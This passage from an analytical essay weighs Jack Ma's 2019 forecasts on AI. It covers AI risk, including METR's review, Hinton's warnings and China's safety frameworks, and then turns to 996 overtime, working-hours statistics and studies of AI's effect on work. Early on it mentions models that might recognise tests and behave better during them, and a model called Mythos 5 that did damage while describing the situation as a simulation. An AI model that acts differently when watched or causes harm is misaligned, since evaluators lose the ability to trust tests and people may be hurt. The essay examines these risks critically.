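The reason they gave matters more than the rating. If a model is safe because it has no inclination to do harm, a stronger model trained the same way may be safe too, but safety that depends on a model being incapable of much harm shrinks with every improvement. OpenAI's agents, for example, doubled their success rate on one class of research tasks between March and October 2026. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a related danger, AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low,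 but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

More capable models may also be harder to check. Anthropic warned that they might recognise a test and behave better during it. Its *Risk Report* lists sudden changes in ability or inclination among the limits of its analysis, and treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. Ma's reasoning has a gap here, because people cannot correct a mistake that leaves them unable to act.

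### From Ma to Hinton at WAIC

In July 2025, six years after Ma's debate, Geoffrey Hinton presented nearly the opposite view at WAIC. Hinton, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, compared AI to a pet tiger cub, which is delightful while small, but whose owner needs to be sure it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up. A year later, METR's reviewers made much the same point about limited capabilities. Hinton thought countries could cooperate on this problem even while competing on others, because no government wants machines to take over.

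Chinese officials were already more cautious about AI than Ma when he spoke in August 2019. That June, a government-appointed expert committee had listed "safe and controllable" among its principles for AI. Official documents have since described a loss of control more openly. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, raised the possibility of AI one day seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. Ma has also become somewhat more cautious, saying in March 2026 that no one was truly prepared for AI.

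Chinese regulators now tell developers to guard against an outcome that Ma dismissed as impossible. That doesn't prove the risk is real, since a government can take up a concern for political reasons. Hinton's standing doesn't make his forecast correct either.

### The best evidence for Ma's optimism

Ma thought AI would help people live longer and healthier lives, and there is good evidence that it can. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial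 showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

The trial tested only one tool, though, and that tool cannot send emails, write software or break into a company. Its skill at reading scans is not evidence of how an AI agent behaves when left alone with an internet connection. A technology with large benefits can also carry a small chance of a very large loss, and that chance can't be estimated from the average benefit.

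The Swedish researchers could also compare two groups of women and count the cancers each method missed. Nobody can run such a trial on the loss of human control, because there is no second world to use as a comparison group. Developers can test their models in simulations, but Mythos 5 did its damage while its output firmly described the situation as a simulation.

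## Working-time records and workplace studies: are hours falling towards 12?

In April 2019, Ma defended the 72-hour week that Chinese technology workers call 996 because it runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Four months later, he said people should work 12 hours a week. Since then, the official average working week has become longer in China and stayed the same in the United States.

### The 996 protest and Ma's reply

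In March 2019 Chinese programmers began a protest called 996.ICU on GitHub, a site where developers share code. According to Chappell (2021), the name comes from an ironic saying among developers that anyone who works 996 risks ending up in an intensive care unit. The protest quickly became GitHub's most popular topic. Workers used it to list the companies with the worst conditions, including Alibaba.

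Ma replied on 11 April in a talk to Alibaba's staff. Gandolfo (2019) translated the opening in *Alibaba Employees Should Work 12-Hour Days*. The best-known line, that being able to work 996 was "a huge blessing", appears in Reuters' *Alibaba founder defends overtime work culture as ‘huge blessing’*. Ma said he had worked 12-hour days himself and didn't regret it. He reasoned that everyone wants success, and that nobody gets it without putting in more time and energy than other people.

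Accounts differ on whether Ma was praising 996 or demanding it. *China's Workers Are Protesting Tech's Deadly '996' Overtime Culture* (Chen, 2019), whose full headline included the claim that Ma "requires it", reported him as saying that Alibaba didn't need people who looked forward to a typical eight-hour office life. *Jack Ma and Richard Liu Voice Support for Intense '996' Work Culture* (Zhao, Hou and Zhou, 2019) reported him as saying in the same talk that no company should force its employees. He probably said both, but the second remark would not have done much to reassure an employee who had just heard the first.

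Three days later, after heavy criticism, Ma published a long post on the social network Weibo. He called forced overtime "inhumane" but praised those who chose it, saying they had found a "passion beyond monetary gains" (Chen, 2019, *Alibaba's Jack Ma Again Endorses China's '996' Overtime Culture*). He wrote that every minute was torture for people who disliked their work. Criticism continued after the post, and CNN (2019) quoted a social media user who asked whether Ma had ever thought about the elderly at home who needed care. An opinion piece in the state newspaper People's Daily had already objected that 996 broke the law and might make companies less innovative.

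Ma's August remark doesn't strictly contradict what he said in April. In April he was advising ambitious young people on how to get ahead in the China of 2019, and in August he was describing how a later society, with better machines and different schools, ought to live. His reason for praising 996, that people get ahead by working more than others, is harder to reconcile with a short week, because that advantage doesn't disappear when machines improve.

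### What the law did about 996

Chinese law had ruled out 996 long before the protest. Yang (2021), in *China's High Court Warns Employers' '996' Schedule Illegal*, gives the limits as an eight-hour day, with overtime pay above 44 hours a week, whereas the People's Daily put the maximum at 40 hours. The 44-hour figure comes from the Labour Law of 1994, and the 40-hour figure from a government regulation that lowered the standard week the following year. The law also limits overtime to 36 hours a month. Someone on 996 who takes two hours of breaks a day still works 60 hours a week, and so reaches the monthly limit in less than two weeks.

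The articles quoted by Human Resources Online also require employers to pay at least 150% of normal wages for overtime, and 200% for work on a rest day if they give no other day off.

In August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and labour ministry jointly issued "typical cases" on 996. Many news outlets reported that the court had ruled 996 illegal, but Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021) describes the cases as edited summaries rather than original decisions. Employees had won all ten, according to China Briefing's *“996” is Ruled Illegal*. In one, a parcel company had fired a worker for refusing overtime under its 996 policy. In another, reported by Chappell, the court held a media company and the firm that had hired a worker named Li jointly responsible for compensating his family.

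Employers could see from the cases how a dispute was likely to end, but a worker still had to start one, which usually meant losing the job. Yang noted that enforcement was loose and that employers had found ways around the rules.

Wired reported in July 2025 that some American AI start-ups had adopted the 996 schedule. One was Rilla, a New York company that sells software for analysing sales conversations, which said that nearly all of its about 80 employees kept to it. A few months earlier, The New York Times had published a memo in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. These reports cover only a few firms, so they can't show how common such hours are. They do suggest that easy access to AI doesn't by itself shorten the working day, since these employees had more access to it than almost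 anyone.

### Official hours in China and the United States

Each month, China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes the average weekly working hours of people employed by enterprises. The average was 46.5 hours in July 2019, half an hour more than a year before, according to the bureau's *National Economy Performed within the Reasonable Range in July* (2019). It was 46.6 in August, the month of the debate, as Yicai Global reported, and 48.3 in October 2026, according to the bureau's Chinese-language release, 国家统计局 (2026).

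Employers' payroll records put the average work week in American private firms outside farming at 34.4 hours in both August 2019 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2019) and November 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation — November 2026*, 2026).

| Average weekly hours | August 2019 | Latest month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: employees of enterprises | 46.6 | 48.3 (October 2026) | +1.7 |
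| US: all private-sector employees outside farming | 34.4 | 34.4 (November 2026) | 0 |
| US: manufacturing | 40.6 | 40.5 (November 2026) | −0.1 |
| US: private-sector production and non-supervisory employees | 33.6 | 33.8 (November 2026) | +0.2 |

Some of the Chinese increase could be seasonal, because the table compares an August with an October. Comparing two Octobers avoids this. The average working week was 48.6 hours in October 2024 (State Council of China, 2024) and shortened by 18 minutes over the next two years. At that pace, it would reach 12 hours in about 240 years.

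The Chinese average of 48.3 hours a week is also high by the standards of Chinese law. It exceeds the standard 40-hour week by 8.3 hours, or about 36 hours a month, which is the legal maximum for overtime.

The gap of almost 14 hours between the two countries is only a rough comparison because the two series measure different things. The Chinese series covers enterprises, so it leaves out farmers and civil servants. A separate yearbook series on urban workers comes from a survey of 340,000 households, according to the bureau's reply to a member of the public (国家统计局, 2024). The American series leaves out the self-employed and government staff. It counts jobs rather than people, so someone with two 20-hour jobs is counted as working two 20-hour weeks. It also measures paid time, including holidays and sick leave, as the notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026)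 explain. Each series is better for tracking change within its own country than for comparing the two countries.

AI might also reduce work by removing jobs instead of shortening weeks. That would lower total hours even if the average week of people still employed stayed the same. But the American bureau's index of total hours worked in the private sector rose by 1.3% between October 2025 and October 2026. Unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November, although the share of adults working or looking for work also fell, from 62.5% to 61.8%.

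### How fast hours would have to fall

Ma gave governments 10 to 20 years to reform their schools but set no date for the short week itself. A generous reading allows the full 20 years, which means a 12-hour week by 2039. If the starting week is H hours and there are n years to go, hours must fall each year by

1 − (12/H)^(1/n).

In August 2019, China's weekly hours (H) were 46.6, and Ma's forecast of 12 hours allowed 20 years (n). Since (12/46.6)^(1/20) is about 0.934, hours had to fall by about 6.6% a year. The same method works for Ma's June 2017 forecast, using 16 hours and 30 years. The table starts both forecasts from the August 2019 figures, which makes almost no difference to the rate for the older one. The last column gives the rate now needed to meet the same deadline.

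| Country and target | Yearly fall needed at the outset | Yearly fall needed from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, 12 hours by 2039 | 6.6% | about 10% |
| US, 12 hours by 2039 | 5.1% | about 8% |
| China, 16 hours by 2047 | 3.5% | about 5% |
| US, 16 hours by 2047 | 2.5% | about 4% |

If hours were falling steadily towards 12, the Chinese week would by now be about 29 hours and the American week between 23 and 24. Hours could instead stay flat for years and then drop once machines become good enough, but the longer they stay flat, the steeper the drop would have to be.

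No large country has kept up such a rate for long. Germany had one of the biggest declines on record, from 3,284 working hours a year in 1870 to 1,354 in 2017, according to *Working Hours* by Giattino, Ortiz-Ospina and Roser, published by Our World in Data. Hours fell by about 0.6% a year, partly because of longer holidays rather than shorter weeks. To reach the easiest target in the table, 16 hours a week in the United States by 2047, hours would now have to fall about six times as fast as they did in Germany.

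The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1930. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he suggested that people might work 15 hours a week within a hundred years, a deadline now four years away. Reaching that from about 48 hours required a fall of just over 1% a year, far slower than the fall Ma predicted. Keynes also expected living standards in the richer countries to rise between four and eight times, and that forecast has proved largely accurate.

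### What AI does to the working day

National averages of working hours can't isolate the effect of AI, because hours also depend on the business cycle and on who is employed. Studies of individual workers come closer to isolating it.

The most careful study comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as software development, teaching and journalism, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with similar workers whose employers didn't. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. Recorded hours didn't change, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Most users said they spent the saved time on other work.

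American workers reported something similar. In a national survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), people who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their working hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4%. These are workers' own estimates, and it is hard to know how long a task would have taken without AI. Even if the estimates are right and workers took all the saved time off, the average American week would be about half an hour shorter.

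Two other studies suggest that AI can lengthen the working day. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used Americans' time-use diaries from 2004 to 2023. People in occupations more exposed to AI came to work longer hours and have less leisure than people in less exposed ones. The effect was stronger where competition was fierce and where AI made workers easier to monitor. But the study compares occupations, so other changes that affected the exposed ones in the same years, such as the spread of remote work, may explain some of the difference.

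Ranganathan and Ye (2026) spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees for *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. The company didn't require anyone to use AI, but those who did worked faster, took on tasks that had belonged to colleagues and let work spill into lunch breaks and evenings, because starting something had become easier. One company of enthusiasts can't represent the whole economy, but the study gives a plausible account of where the time saved in Denmark might have gone.

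All four studies examined tools from 2025 or earlier, mostly chatbots that answered questions. The AI agents of late 2026 can complete tasks that take a person several hours, so they probably save more time. But the American figure for November had not started to fall, as it should have if agents were already shortening the working week on a large scale.

Employers can cut hours quickly when they choose to. Fan and colleagues, writing in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, described a trial in which 141 organisations in six countries gave nearly 2,900 employees a four-day week for six months without cutting their pay. Their burnout fell and their job satisfaction rose compared with those of employees at 12 firms that kept their usual hours. The organisations had volunteered, so they were probably the ones best suited to a shorter week. They saved time mainly by cutting wasteful activities such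 as needless meetings, and did not rely on AI. AI might make such changes easier, but four eight-hour days still come to 32 hours, nearly three times the 12 that Ma predicted.

### Why higher output need not shorten the week

Over the long run, output per hour in American businesses has grown by about 2% a year. If Americans took all of that gain as free time and none as income, their working week would shrink by about 2% a year and reach 12 hours around 2080. For it to reach 12 hours by 2039, productivity would have to grow by 8% or 9% a year and living standards would have to stay flat. AI may eventually bring growth that fast, but people have never chosen to take all their productivity gains as leisure.

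Most people couldn't afford to work only 12 hours a week at their current hourly pay. The average American private-sector employee earned $38.10 an hour in November 2026, or about $1,310 for a week of 34.4 hours. Twelve hours at that rate would bring in $457, and matching the full weekly income would take about $109 an hour. Without such a raise, a short week is a hardship, and 4.5 million Americans were already working part time in November because they couldn't get full-time hours.

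Whether hourly pay reaches $109 depends on who receives the gains from AI. Pay rose by 3% before inflation in the year to November, and at that pace it would take about 36 years to get there. If most of the gains go to shareholders rather than workers, the shareholders will be able to afford to work less, but many of them already don't depend on wages.

Competition also works against shorter hours. A firm whose staff finish their work by Wednesday can send them home or give them more to do. If it sends them home while its rivals give their staff more work, it may lose customers. Laws and unions have often solved this problem by imposing the same limit on everyone. China's government, for example, cut the standard week from 44 hours to 40. Ma called for new schools but said little about new labour laws, although employers will still set the hours of people who learned to paint and dance at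 school.

Keynes saw another obstacle. He distinguished needs people feel whatever others have, such as food, from needs they satisfy only by rising above others, and he thought the second kind might be insatiable. Ma's speech in April 2019 appealed to the second kind when he asked his staff how they could succeed without working longer than other people. Even if most people worked 12 hours a week, an ambitious person could get ahead by working 20.
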